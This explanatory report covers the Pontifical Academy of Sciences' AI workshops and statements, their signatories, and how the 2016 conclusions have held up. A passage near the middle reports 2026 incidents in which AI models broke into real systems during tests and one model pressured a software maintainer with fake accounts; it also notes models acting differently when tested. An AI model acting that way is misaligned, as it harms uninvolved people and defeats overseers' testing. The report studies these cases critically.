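# The Pontifical Academy of Sciences and Artificial Intelligence: Its Workshops, Statements and Influence

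## What is the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, and who speaks through it?

The Pontifical Academy of Sciences is the Vatican's academy for the natural sciences and mathematics. Up to eighty scientists belong to it, usually for life, and they may hold any religion or none. They meet in the Casina Pio IV, a sixteenth-century villa in the Vatican Gardens, and report their findings to other scientists and to the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church. A short official profile, the Holy See's *Pontifical Academy of Sciences*, lists six areas of work: fundamental science, global problems, the problems of developing countries, science policy, bioethics and epistemology (the theory of knowledge). Artificial intelligence is not one of the six, but the Academy has held meetings on it since 2016. The resulting statements carry less authority than an official Church position, though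 an outsider could easily mistake them for one, because of who the members are, who chooses the speakers and who signs the text.

### From the Lynxes to the present statutes

In 1603 Federico Cesi, an eighteen-year-old Roman nobleman, and three other young men founded the Accademia dei Lincei, the "academy of the lynxes", named for the animal's sharp eyesight. Cesi wanted a method based on observation and experiment, and the group used microscopes and telescopes. Galileo joined some years later. The encyclopedia entry *Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (2002) in one place calls Galileo the academy's leader, but elsewhere describes Cesi as leading it and Galileo as a recruit. The academy closed after Cesi's death in 1630.

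Pope Pius IX revived the academy in 1847, when the popes still ruled a state in central Italy, and called it the Pontifical Academy of the New Lynxes. It split after Italian troops took Rome in 1870. One part became Italy's national academy, which still exists, and the other stayed with the pope. Pius XI refounded the papal part on 28 October 1936 and gave it its present name. News reports often give the founding date as 1603, as the Malay Mail (2024) did, but that is when a predecessor was founded.

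Paul VI updated the statutes in 1976. Their stated goal is "the promotion of the progress of the mathematical, physical and natural sciences", together with the study of related questions in epistemology. According to *The Pontifical Academy of Sciences*, a page on the history of mathematics site MacTutor last revised in 2018, those statutes still held apart from two minor changes by John Paul II, who raised the membership from 70 to 80 in 1986 and the governing council from five to seven in 1995.

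The Academy's statutes allow it to take up the ethics of a technology, though its stated goal does not require this. The article after the goal lists permitted activities, including meetings on technical problems that matter for the development of the world's peoples, and research that can help others explore "moral, social and spiritual questions". A workshop on what AI systems should be built to do fits comfortably within that list.

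### Members and officers

The existing academicians elect new members, and the pope then appoints them. The two steps can have different dates. Tsinghua University's *Professor Anming Meng Elected as an Ordinary Academician of the Pontifical Academy* (2025) dates the formal election of Meng, a developmental biologist, to 20 February 2025, fifteen days before the Vatican announced the appointment. The pope's final say over membership fits the description in EWTN's *Pontifical Academy of Science* of a body directly responsible to the pope.

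Besides the eighty ordinary members, the Academy has a few honorary members and some who belong because of another post they hold, such as the director of the Vatican Observatory. It has no separate class for foreign members because it considers no one foreign. *Pontificia Academia Scientiarvm*, a profile by the InterAcademy Partnership, the worldwide network of science academies, puts the number of countries represented at 36.

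The criteria for election are scientific merit and a "high moral profile", and religious belief is not required. The usual example is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said many times that he did not believe in God but received the Academy's Pius XI Medal in 1975 and a seat in 1986, under John Paul II. Pius XI gave the theological reason for not requiring belief in the document that refounded the Academy. He held that real science never conflicts with the truth of the Christian faith, so he asked academicians only to advance science. There is also a practical reason, because the Holy See wants reliable scientific information and screening scientists for orthodoxy would make it less reliable.

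The pope picks the president from among the members, and the president leads the Academy with the help of the council and the chancellor. The chancellor runs the permanent office. Both chancellors during the AI meetings have been senior churchmen, so in practice the chancellor also connects the scientists with the rest of the Vatican. Newspapers sometimes confuse the two roles. The Southern Cross, for example, titled its report on the appointment of a new chancellor *Cardinal Turkson to head pontifical academies of sciences, social sciences* (2022).

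Werner Arber, a Nobel Prize-winning microbiologist and the academy's first Protestant president, was in office during its first AI workshop in 2016. Joachim von Braun, an agricultural economist, succeeded him on 21 June 2017. Bishop Marcelo Sánchez Sorondo was chancellor until 2022, when he was succeeded by Cardinal Peter Turkson, who had previously run the Vatican department for human development. GCatholic's *Pontifical Academies of Sciences*, a directory of Church offices, dates Turkson's appointment to 4 April of that year. Turkson is also chancellor of the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, a separate body for economics, law, sociology and politics that John Paul II founded in 1994. People often confuse the two academies, which also share the villa.

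Von Braun and Turkson were both still in office on 24 September 2026, when Leo XIV (2026), in *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences*, thanked them by name and title at the plenary session, a meeting of the whole Academy held every two years.

### How a meeting becomes a text

The organisers of a meeting choose a theme and draw up a guest list. Plenary guests are mainly academicians. Workshops and "study weeks" also include outside experts, who may outnumber the members. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company Google DeepMind, attended the 2016 workshop as an outside expert, eight years before he joined the Academy.

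The invitation list matters because people who are not invited have no hand in the conclusions. In at least one known case, the chancellor and some senior members had an invitation withdrawn. Emails from 2015 show they were alarmed that a French scientist would attend a high-level Vatican summit, according to a summary of earlier reporting in the National Catholic Register's *Pope Francis Appoints UCLA Astrophysicist to Pontifical Academy of Sciences*. The case had nothing to do with AI, and a single line of summary is thin evidence about motives. Still, it is a reason to ask how much the organisers' choice of guests determined any consensus reached at the Casina.

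Sources disagree about who pays for the Academy's work. According to the 2002 encyclopedia entry, the Holy See meets the Academy's expenses. According to the National Catholic Register's summary, outside groups that take part in the conferences apparently pay most or all of the costs. Both could be right, since the entry is much older and funding may have changed, or the Holy See could pay for the institution while partners pay for particular events. Neither source covers who paid for the AI meetings.

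The organisers then circulate a programme that frames the discussion in advance. For its 2024 plenary, the Pontifical Academy of Sciences (2024) asked whether AI might speed up humanity's transformation of the planet, and whether it "may help human intelligence in achieving a sustainable Anthropocene" (the proposed name for the age in which human activity dominates the Earth). The programme also draws on earlier meetings, with a footnote referring to a 2019 conference on robotics and AI and the resulting book.

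The final statement follows the talks and discussion. It is a short text of findings and recommendations in the participants' names. The full papers are published later, sometimes much later. Proceedings of plenaries go into a series called *Acta*, and the larger conference volumes into *Scripta Varia*. A third series, *Documenta*, is for short texts that the Academy wants to publish quickly. It includes both declarations by the academicians and speeches by popes, which have very different standing.

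### What authority a statement has

A final statement commits only the people who signed it. It does not commit the pope or the Catholic bishops, whose official teaching is called the magisterium, and Catholics have no religious duty to accept it. Nor does a workshop statement commit academicians who did not attend. A plenary statement comes closer to representing the Academy as a whole, though it is still a statement by scientists.

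Pius XII told the academicians in 1940 that the Church acknowledged their "complete freedom in method and research", and a body with that freedom cannot also be an organ of doctrine. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's separate academy for bioethics, works under closer supervision. The statutes that the Holy See (2016) issued for it provide for a counsellor who checks its statements against Catholic doctrine. The new statutes of February 2026 keep the post (InfoVaticana, *The Pope promulgates new statutes for the Pontifical Academy for Life*, 2026).

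A statement from the Academy of Sciences carries the scientific standing of its signatories and the prestige of its Vatican location. A directory entry, also titled *Pontifical Academy of Sciences*, lists "authoritative advice on scientific and technological matters" among the Academy's aims. That authority rests on expertise. On a question such as how a learning system works, the signatories have that expertise if the relevant specialists took part. On whether governments should ban a weapon, they are informed citizens with a strong case, and a reader should weigh that case.

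The Academy's statements are formally distinct from the pope's, but the two are easy to confuse in practice. The final statement of the Academy's 2022 plenary quotes at some length from a speech Pope Francis gave to its members in 2018, but the recommendations around the quotation are the Academy's own (Pontifical Academy of Sciences, 2022). A pope's speech to the Academy can likewise be mistaken for the Academy's position. When Leo XIV spoke to the academicians in September 2026 about AI's promise for medicine and its use for surveillance and manipulation, he was drawing on his own encyclical (a papal letter of high doctrinal weight). Delivering the speech to the academicians did not make its contents findings of the Academy.

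According to one story, Pius XII told the Academy in November 1951 that recent astronomy confirmed the opening of Genesis. Georges Lemaître, a priest and cosmologist who later became the Academy's president, then asked for a private meeting and told the pope that science and scripture should not be mixed in that way. MacTutor presents this only as a widely circulated version of events. Even if it is untrue, the story illustrates how the arrangement is meant to work, with scientists answering for the science.

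An event's location can also mislead readers about who is responsible for it. Other groups hold events in the Casina, and journalists call many different gatherings a Vatican summit. Catholic World Report's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI* (2026) used that phrase for a three-day meeting on AI security risks, which ended on 16 July 2026 with a declaration signed by experts. The phrase describes where the meeting was held and does not establish that the Academy wrote the declaration.

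### AI researchers among the members

Pope Francis appointed Hassabis an ordinary member on 8 March 2024. The notice in the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2024) lists five others, including the Nobel Prize-winning astrophysicists Andrea Ghez and Didier Queloz. Its short biography of Hassabis names only one honour, the Academy's own Pius XI Medal, which is awarded every two years to a promising scientist under 45. If the Academy kept to the age limit, Hassabis must have received the medal before his birthday in July 2021. Hawking also received the medal before he became a member. By 2024 the academicians had known Hassabis for at least eight years, first as a guest and then as a medallist.

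Nobody else in the recent notices works on AI. The five appointments of 7 March 2025 went to two geneticists, a developmental biologist, a planetary geophysicist and a scholar of water policy, Cecilia Tortajada. The phrase "a Doctor of Philosophy and Technology" in the headline of Catholic News World's *Pope Francis Appoints New Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (2025) is the wording of Tortajada's doctorate from a Stockholm university and does not mean that she works on AI.

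Under Leo XIV, the political theorist Adrian Pabst joined the Academy of Social Sciences in December 2025, followed by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele in February 2026 and the economist Vera Songwe in March 2026. These can be mistaken for appointments to the Academy of Sciences. The Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2026), its December 2025 predecessor and Harvard University's *Pope Leo XIV names epidemiology professor, human flourishing expert* record the correct academy. No 2026 appointment to the Academy of Sciences itself has come to light, though one may have been overlooked.

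Hassabis's seat lets him vote on new members and take part in the plenaries and study groups for life. It is not a Vatican job, and the directory entry does not list him among the council members. The appointment does not mean that the pope endorsed Google DeepMind or that Hassabis accepts Catholic teaching. The Malay Mail presented it as part of an effort by Francis to influence the spread of AI, and linked it to his call three months earlier for a global treaty on the technology. Francis may well have welcomed the choice for that reason, but under the normal procedure the academicians would have proposed Hassabis, and they had sufficient scientific grounds to do so.

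Hassabis runs a company whose fortunes depend on how governments treat AI. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) lists him as chief executive of both DeepMind and its drug-discovery sister company, Isomorphic Labs. He stands to gain or lose a great deal if the Academy recommends strict rules for powerful models or advises against them. Aleteia's *Google AI expert named to Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (2024) touched on this tension when it described him as both invested in the race to develop AI and among those who have most alerted the public to its risks.

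Company heads who warn about AI still have a commercial interest in it. They can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and also favour the remedies that best suit large companies, such as licensing rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. But an academy that excluded everyone with a commercial stake would know less about the most capable systems, because companies build them and publish only part of what they learn. The problem also predates AI. The National Catholic Reporter lists Jennifer Doudna as a member of the Academy. She shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR and has co-founded companies that develop it.

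Hassabis is one of eighty members and cannot dictate a statement, and there is no evidence that he has tried to steer one. But a joint statement does not show who argued for which sentence or who got the wording softened, so readers cannot allow for anyone's interests. A line disclosing interests beside each name would help. The Academy's published membership criteria cover merit and character but not commercial ties. No public reply from Hassabis or the Academy about the conflict of interest has come to light.

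## What did the 2016 workshop conclude, and how has it held up?

The Academy held its first workshop on AI, "Power and Limits of Artificial Intelligence", at the Casina Pio IV on 30 November and 1 December 2016. Twenty people signed the final statement of roughly 500 words. They saw no sign that a runaway machine intelligence was close, and they worried more about jobs, inequality, weapons and children. They also suggested that AI software might one day have to pass safety tests before release. Most of this was sensible at the time, but ten years later their description of what machines could not yet do looks dated. Compulsory testing would still go further than the American state laws on advanced AI.

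### How the meeting came about

The Academy came to AI through neuroscience. Antonio Battro, of Argentina's national academy of education, and Stanislas Dehaene, an academician and cognitive neuroscientist at the Collège de France in Paris, edited the workshop's proceedings and probably organised the workshop too. In *Power and Limits of Artificial Intelligence*, Battro and Dehaene (2017) presented the workshop as a sequel to the Academy's earlier work on neuroplasticity and education (2011) and on neuroscience and the human person (2012). They asked how far machine learning had come and whether machines could mimic every aspect of brain function.

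The Pontifical Academy of Sciences also had a smaller precedent in computing, a working group on big data that met in November 2015. The group is listed in the programme of the Academy's 2024 plenary, *Science for Sustainability and Wellbeing in the Anthropocene* (2024). AI was also in the news, because earlier in 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go. DTU Compute's *Current Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the announcement of a Danish university workshop held a week before the Vatican one, used AlphaGo as its example of fast progress in specialised AI.

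*Pope Francis meets Stephen Hawking at Vatican science conference* (Glatz, 2016) dates the plenary session on how science and technology affect people and the planet to 25–29 November. The workshop began the next day. Francis spoke to the plenary session about ecology. Battro and Dehaene reprinted a passage of his speech at the front of the AI volume, though it does not mention AI. According to DW's *Pope meets physicist Stephen Hawking* (2016), the pope also urged researchers to "work free of political, economic or ideological interests". Two days later, the heads of AI research at Google DeepMind and Facebook joined the discussion.

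### The talks

Battro and Dehaene arranged the papers in two groups. The first covers the state of the art in AI, robotics and brain modelling. The second is about the "putative prerogatives of the human brain", such as creativity, consciousness and ethics, and whether machines could have them. Even in the first group, three of the six papers are about brains: Wolf Singer on the cerebral cortex, Alexandre Pouget on the neural basis of decisions and Patricia Churchland on motivation. Neither Hassabis nor Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of AI research, has a paper in that group. Their views are recorded mainly in interviews with journalists.

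Hassabis gave a talk on the first day titled "Towards Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence is a system that can handle the whole range of intellectual tasks, not just one. *Vatican weighs in on power, limits of artificial intelligence* (Harris, 2016), a Catholic News Agency report, describes his approach as building systems that learn directly from data and experience and so work out tasks for themselves. Hassabis told Harris that technology is neutral and that "it depends on what you end up using that technology for". He also said DeepMind had an ethics board to keep the research from getting out of hand. In Rome Reports' *Vatican analyzes the difference between humans and robots amidst AI advancements* (2016), he was most enthusiastic about AI as a tool for experts in medicine and science.

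LeCun talked to Harris mostly about products. Facebook users uploaded about a billion photos a day, and the company's systems recognised what was in them, chose which to show and described them to blind people. LeCun expected self-driving cars and better medical imaging within years or decades. He considered machines taking over the world a matter for "philosophical discussions" and not an immediate problem, because nobody had technology nearly powerful enough.

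Dehaene's talk on the second day, "What is consciousness, and could machines have it?", is the easiest to reconstruct, because it shares its title with a *Science* paper he co-wrote. Dehaene's theory is that many specialised parts of the brain work unconsciously and separately. The brain can process a word, for instance, that flashes by too quickly for the person to see. Information becomes conscious when it enters a circuit, the "global neuronal workspace", that shares it among all those parts. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017) called the unconscious processing C0, the sharing C1, and a system's monitoring of itself C2. They argued that the machines of the day, despite their successes, still did mostly C0.

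On this view, machine consciousness is an engineering problem. Dehaene told Harris that it was unclear whether AI had any limit, and Dehaene and Naccache (2026) still hold that a machine could copy everything involved in consciousness. The usual philosophical objection is that a machine could share and monitor information without feeling anything. Dehaene and Naccache's answer is in effect a definition, that information entering the workspace is what people call being conscious of it. Anyone who thinks this definition leaves out feeling will not accept the conclusion about machines.

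### Who signed

The Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Final Statement of the Workshop* (2016) prints 21 names, but the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke appears twice. Sorted by main field, the 20 people are:

| Field | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | Olaf Blanke, Stanislas Dehaene, John Donoghue, Alexandre Pouget, Mariano Sigman, Wolf Singer | 6 |
| Psychology and cognitive science | Laura Schulz, Elizabeth Spelke, Josh Tenenbaum | 3 |
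| AI and computer science | Demis Hassabis, Yann LeCun, Manuela Veloso | 3 |
| Philosophy | Patricia Churchland, Laurie Ann Paul | 2 |
| Physics and astronomy | Stephen Hawking, Pierre Léna | 2 |
| Mathematics | Cédric Villani | 1 |
| Microbiology | Werner Arber | 1 |
| Education | Antonio Battro | 1 |
| Church administration | Marcelo Sánchez Sorondo | 1 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Tenenbaum builds computer models of thought and could count as an AI researcher, and Churchland's philosophy is largely about neuroscience. Reclassifying them would not change the overall balance much. Nine of the 20 people on the list study brains or minds, and Hassabis, one of the three AI researchers, has a doctorate in neuroscience. The list includes no economist, lawyer or arms-control specialist, although much of the statement is about economics and public policy. Arber, the Academy's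 president, told Harris that AI was outside his field.

### Current trends and the "run-away intelligence"

The signatories began with research on abilities that "define us as humans". They listed language and the handling of symbols, learning from a single example, judging one's own performance and confidence, forming goals, "program induction" (working out a procedure from examples of its results), and joining separate modules into one general-purpose system. The last item looks a lot like Dehaene's C1, and self-evaluation looks like C2. Sigman, another signatory, has also worked on the theory, according to the opening slides of *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?* (Dehaene, 2026), a lecture at the Collège de France. No drafts have come to light, so we can only guess who wrote the list.

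The brain scientists at the 2016 workshop naturally measured AI against the human brain, and they concluded that it "remains far from human" and lacked "an overarching mathematical framework". The first point was plainly true of systems that could play Go or label photographs and do little else. But the comparison does not show how fast the gap might close, or what a machine might do while still unlike a person.

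Learning from few examples was among the first items to be disputed. At a Paris debate on 9 July 2022, Dehaene argued that people can learn from very few examples, sometimes from one, and Jane Wang of DeepMind pointed out that large models could now do something similar with examples supplied at the time of use (Chen Institute, 2022).

Progress with symbols and programs followed. In August 2026, the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) described AI as tackling problems once thought beyond it. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

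Results on judging confidence are more mixed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer a question correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, while the firm's October figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4%. So some leading models guess on most of the questions they can't answer, though they are no less capable than models that rarely do.

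General-purpose work is in between. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). "Far from human" no longer describes such a system well, although its work still fell short of a professional's on most projects.

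The remark about mathematics has held up best. In the abstract of his Collège de France talk *Learning mechanisms*, the mathematician Stéphane Mallat writes that the principles behind neural networks' learning "remain poorly understood". The programme shown with Aghion (2025), *Should we fear AI?*, lists another talk by Mallat, on the "mathematical mysteries" of AI, at the college's October 2025 symposium.

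The best-known finding is that there was no evidence for "the imminent emergence of a run-away intelligence with a will of its own". This was correct on the evidence of December 2016, and no such intelligence appeared in the years just after. The claim was also narrow, with no timescale beyond "imminent", so Hawking, who had warned publicly about the long-term danger, could sign it alongside LeCun, who was much less worried. Castellanos (2017) reported in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* that four months later LeCun put human-level AI decades off, but the statement contains no such forecast.

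In 2026 AI models did break into real computer systems. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases that had occurred during security tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide anything. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests.

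These models were doing a job people had given them, so they are poor examples of "a will of its own". A separate case is harder to attribute to confusion about what was real. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). This is still not a runaway intelligence, but it shows that a system can do serious wrong in pursuit of an assigned task without a will of its own. The signatories' phrase draws attention away from that possibility.

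"Run-away" can also mean that AI improves AI faster and faster, and there is now some evidence on this. The independent evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the change. A doubling is far short of an explosion, but nobody could have reported one in 2016.

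### Benefits and dangers

According to the section on benefits, AI could, if "used as a toolkit", help in every area of science and with problems such as energy and ecology, where there is too much data for people to grasp. It could also improve medical care in combination with robotics and brain-computer interfaces. Donoghue was already working on such interfaces, which pick up brain signals so that people with strokes or spinal injuries can regain some movement. The best later evidence for the claim about science is AlphaFold's prediction of protein structures, for which Hassabis received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

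The signatories listed job losses first among the dangers. They wrote that "millions of jobs are being lost to computerized devices", widening gaps in income and knowledge. They described this as already happening but gave no figure or source. The claim also covers every kind of computerised device, so it is hard to test as a claim about AI. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". If AI had already replaced workers on a huge scale without a fall in output, output per worker should have risen clearly. The worry may yet prove right, but as a description of 2016 it went beyond the signatories' evidence or expertise.

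They made other claims more cautiously. They said that with AI "in the hands of companies", its revenues "may no longer be redistributed equitably", and that military use might start a costly arms race. They did not call for a ban on any weapon.

The passage on children is modest and has held up well. The signatories, several of whom study how children learn, said that people might lose motivation where AI outperforms them and that the effect of intelligent assistants on the developing brain was unknown. It is still fair to call that effect unknown, although use has become common. Nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have tried a chatbot or AI companion, according to a Common Sense Media survey that OPB reported in October 2026. A Gallup study of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which 404 Media reported a month later, found more loneliness among those who used AI as a friend. The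 study does not show whether AI use causes loneliness, since lonely people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot.

### Value functions, outside boards and crash tests

The recommendations include a short warning about "value functions", which "may have unexpected biases or inhuman consequences". A value function is the score that an AI system is designed to maximize. The system compares possible actions by that score alone, so anything the designers left out of it has no effect on the system's choice. Suppose a company scores a news feed by the minutes people spend on it. If angry posts hold attention longest, the feed will fill with them, even though nobody at the company wanted to make the public angry.

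This is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's remark that technology is neutral and everything depends on its use. In the example, the harm comes from the design, and the users and the company may all mean well. Churchland's paper title, "Motivations and Drives Are Computationally Messy", suggests why a good score is hard to write. In remarks for an induction ceremony the same year, Churchland (2016) described the neocortex as "a kind of soft-tissue computer" connected to much older structures for motivation and emotion. If human wants come from such a messy system, a single number is unlikely to capture them. The signatories did not develop the point, which Stuart Russell later made central to a theory of AI safety. But it fits the 2026 break-ins better than the line about a runaway will does, because the models in those cases pursued a set task too single-mindedly.

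On oversight, the signatories gave designers "a primary responsibility" for safety. They welcomed companies' in-house ethics boards and their membership of non-profit groups that set good practice. They named no companies, but Hassabis had just told Harris about DeepMind's ethics board, and LeCun had told Harris about helping to set up the Partnership on AI, a forum founded by Facebook, Google and three other firms. So two of the signatories were, in effect, welcoming their own initiatives. The signatories also made a tougher demand, calling for "external civil boards" to evaluate all technologies, including military ones, repeatedly and openly.

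Outside evaluation of AI companies now exists, though it is less open than that. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its November 2026 assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

The last proposal, which compares AI with cars, is that developers might have to put a program through safety and ethics tests before releasing it. These could check for racial bias or harm to society. A crash test works because the regulator fixes the collision and the passing mark in advance. No short list covers the ways an AI system can fail, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Testing can still be useful, but it is harder to carry out than the comparison with cars suggests.

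Three American states have since legislated on the most advanced AI:

- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers.
- **New York's RAISE Act**, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).
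- **Illinois's SB 315**, which takes effect at the start of 2027, adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

None of these duties is a test that a model must pass before release. The Illinois audits come closest to the outside boards, but they apply to companies and do not provide civilian review of military technology. There is also no evidence that lawmakers in the three states drew on the Academy's statement or knew of it. Villani is a more plausible channel to policy. Collège de France's *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2018), the programme for the launch of France's national AI strategy, lists LeCun among the speakers and shows Villani, by then a member of parliament and author of a report on AI, opening the day. It does not mention the Vatican meeting,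 so the only link is the people involved.

### Press coverage and criticism

The workshop got most of its attention from the Catholic press, but a search makes that coverage look larger than it was because Angelus News (2016) and Canada's *Catholic Register* carried the same report by Harris, including the misspelling of Hawking as "Hawkins". The Canadian headline presented the Vatican as weighing in on AI, although the front matter of the proceedings attributes the opinions to the participants, not to the Academy. Harris based the story on interviews and did not mention the final statement, so readers learned about Facebook's photo recognition but not about outside boards or crash tests.

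Rome Reports gave a more religious account, naming the soul and the moral compass as what still set humans apart, whereas the signatories did not mention the soul. Dominique Lambert of the University of Namur, who was not a signatory, told the programme that machines could not make moral decisions. Dehaene, who was a signatory, told Harris that a machine making ethical judgments like a human's would not be a problem in itself, and that the difficulty was how to achieve it.

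No published criticism of the statement from researchers worried about advanced AI is known. Their likely objection is clear from an open letter of January 2015, signed by Hawking and dozens of AI experts. It called for research on how to avoid building something uncontrollable, and such research should be done before the danger is imminent. The Academy's signatories asked for safe design, evaluation and tests, but not for work on keeping control of a system more capable than its makers. LeCun's answer at the time was that the necessary technology did not exist. He was right, but less than ten years passed between the statement and the first break-ins, and research on control would have needed at least that long. Hawking's own contribution to the proceedings was a one-page comment on the ethics of AI.

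## What did the later meetings add, and what part did Stuart Russell play?

The Academy's later meetings widened its discussion of AI from brains and jobs to poverty, farming, finance, war and life alongside robots. They also revealed disagreements, most clearly in a 2021 book in which two senior figures from the Vatican's academies differed on whether a robot could ever be a person. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a leading writer on AI safety, is not documented as having spoken at any Academy meeting, but he has taken part in Vatican-linked work on AI organised by other bodies.

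### From democracy to robots

In March 2018 the Casina Pio IV hosted a workshop called "Artificial Intelligence and Democracy". Gomes (2019) mentioned it in one line of *Vatican conference on robotics and artificial intelligence*, without naming any speakers or reporting any conclusions. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences left it out when listing its earlier work on AI and data for its 2024 plenary, perhaps because another body had organised the workshop.

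The next meeting, "Robotics, AI and Humanity", had a much wider scope. The Academy held it jointly with the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences on 16 and 17 May 2019. The organisers thought people had studied AI's effects sector by sector and paid too little attention to how those effects were connected. According to Gomes, they also wanted to compare rich countries with poor ones, cities with the countryside, and the young with the old.

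The participants issued a concluding statement, and a 22-chapter open-access book followed, *Robotics, AI, and Humanity*, edited by von Braun, Archer and colleagues (2021). Its introduction is based partly on that statement. The editors named von Braun's own research centre at the University of Bonn and the Research Council of Norway as the book's backers, so outside money paid for at least part of the project.

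### Old wording, new subjects

Parts of the introduction closely follow the 2016 statement.

| Subject | 2016 statement | 2021 introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | "great promise to address some of our most intractable" problems | "much potential to address some of our most intractable" problems |
| Place of humans | consequences that "may ultimately challenge the place of humans in society" | the same nine words |
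| Human limits | AI "may help us overcome our cognitive limitations" | AI "may help us overcome some of our cognitive limitations" |
| Medicine | with brain-computer interfaces, AI "may bring unique advances" | such combinations "already bring unique support to patients" |

The editors' footnote credits the 2019 statement but does not mention the 2016 one. The overlap is not very surprising, because four of the 2016 signatories (Dehaene, Léna, Sánchez Sorondo and Singer) wrote chapters and Sánchez Sorondo was also an editor. But the two texts are therefore not independent, and where they agree, the later group may just have reused a sentence from the earlier text.

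The contributors changed more than the wording did. Economists, lawyers, sociologists and specialists in war and disarmament, all missing from the first workshop, wrote chapters. None of the three AI researchers who signed in 2016 did. Maximo Torero wrote about food security, and Frank Pasquale about lenders and insurers that use AI to judge their customers. Laurence Devillers covered machines that detect and imitate emotion.

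The book is more careful about poverty than the 2016 signatories were about jobs. In their chapter, von Braun and Heike Baumüller write that there is little information on how AI affects poor people. They find that it could help or harm poor households in each area they consider, including health care, schooling, public services, paid work and the family farm. A farmer might get better advice from a phone, for example, or might lose seasonal work to a machine. Von Braun and Baumüller ask for models and field evidence. The editors likewise call the effects on the poor "unclear", which is better supported than the 2016 claim that "millions of jobs are being lost".

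### Could a robot be conscious?

The book includes the paper by Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider with the same title as Dehaene's 2016 talk. On their theory, consciousness consists of sharing information and monitoring oneself. Their example of a machine that does neither is a car with a low-fuel light. The light comes on, but the rest of the car doesn't use the information. The engine burns fuel as before, and the car passes petrol stations marked on its own navigation map. A car with both abilities would estimate its range, allow for a faulty gauge and stop for fuel in time. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider argue that such a machine would behave as if it were conscious.

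The phrase "as if" leaves room for doubt, which they try to reduce with evidence from patients. Some people with damage to the visual cortex have blindsight. They can often point to an object they say they cannot see, though they believe they are guessing. These patients have lost the sharing and the self-monitoring, and also the experience of seeing. If the experience always disappears when those computations do, it may consist of nothing else.

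Markus Gabriel, a philosopher at Bonn, reaches the opposite conclusion in the next chapter of the volume edited by von Braun and colleagues. He argues that consciousness belongs to the whole relationship between an animal and its environment. A robot is not an animal, so in his view it is not and could not become conscious, however well it processes information. Gabriel also thinks the difference matters ethically, because people find out what they ought to do partly by working out who they are, and they can't delegate that to a machine.

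The many definitions of "consciousness" explain only part of the disagreement, though the editors treat them as the main cause. Each side's argument also has a gap that a better definition would not fill, and no experiment now available would settle the disagreement. The blindsight cases show which computations accompany experience in living human brains, but not whether the same computations would produce it in silicon. Gabriel needs a reason why being alive matters. Without one, his conclusion follows only from his definition, which someone who builds a very capable robot can reject.

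### Persons, friends and instruments

Sánchez Sorondo, then chancellor of both academies, argues from theology that a robot cannot be a person. In his view, human beings are made in the image of God and have a spiritual soul. The soul makes them free and able to act morally, and matter alone cannot produce it. Engineers only arrange matter, so nothing they build can have a soul. In the summary by von Braun and colleagues, robots may at most be "images of human beings", which people make as instruments for the good of society.

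Margaret Archer, a sociologist who had led the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences until March 2019, was much more open to the idea. In her chapter on friendship, she separated being a person from having a human body. She thought being a person depended on having a first-person perspective, the ability to reflect on oneself, and things one cares about. If a robot developed these while working with someone over a long period, she saw no reason in principle why the two could not become friends. Most contributors agreed with Sánchez Sorondo's conclusion, though some thought "command and control" might be the wrong model for dealing with robots.

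Sánchez Sorondo's argument is valid if one accepts its premises, but many academicians do not believe in a soul and would need a different argument. Archer's does not depend on religious belief, but it has a practical weakness, because conversation is poor evidence of a first-person perspective. A chatbot can talk fluently about its worries and plans because its training text is full of people doing so, and someone could feel a real friendship with a system that has no inner life.

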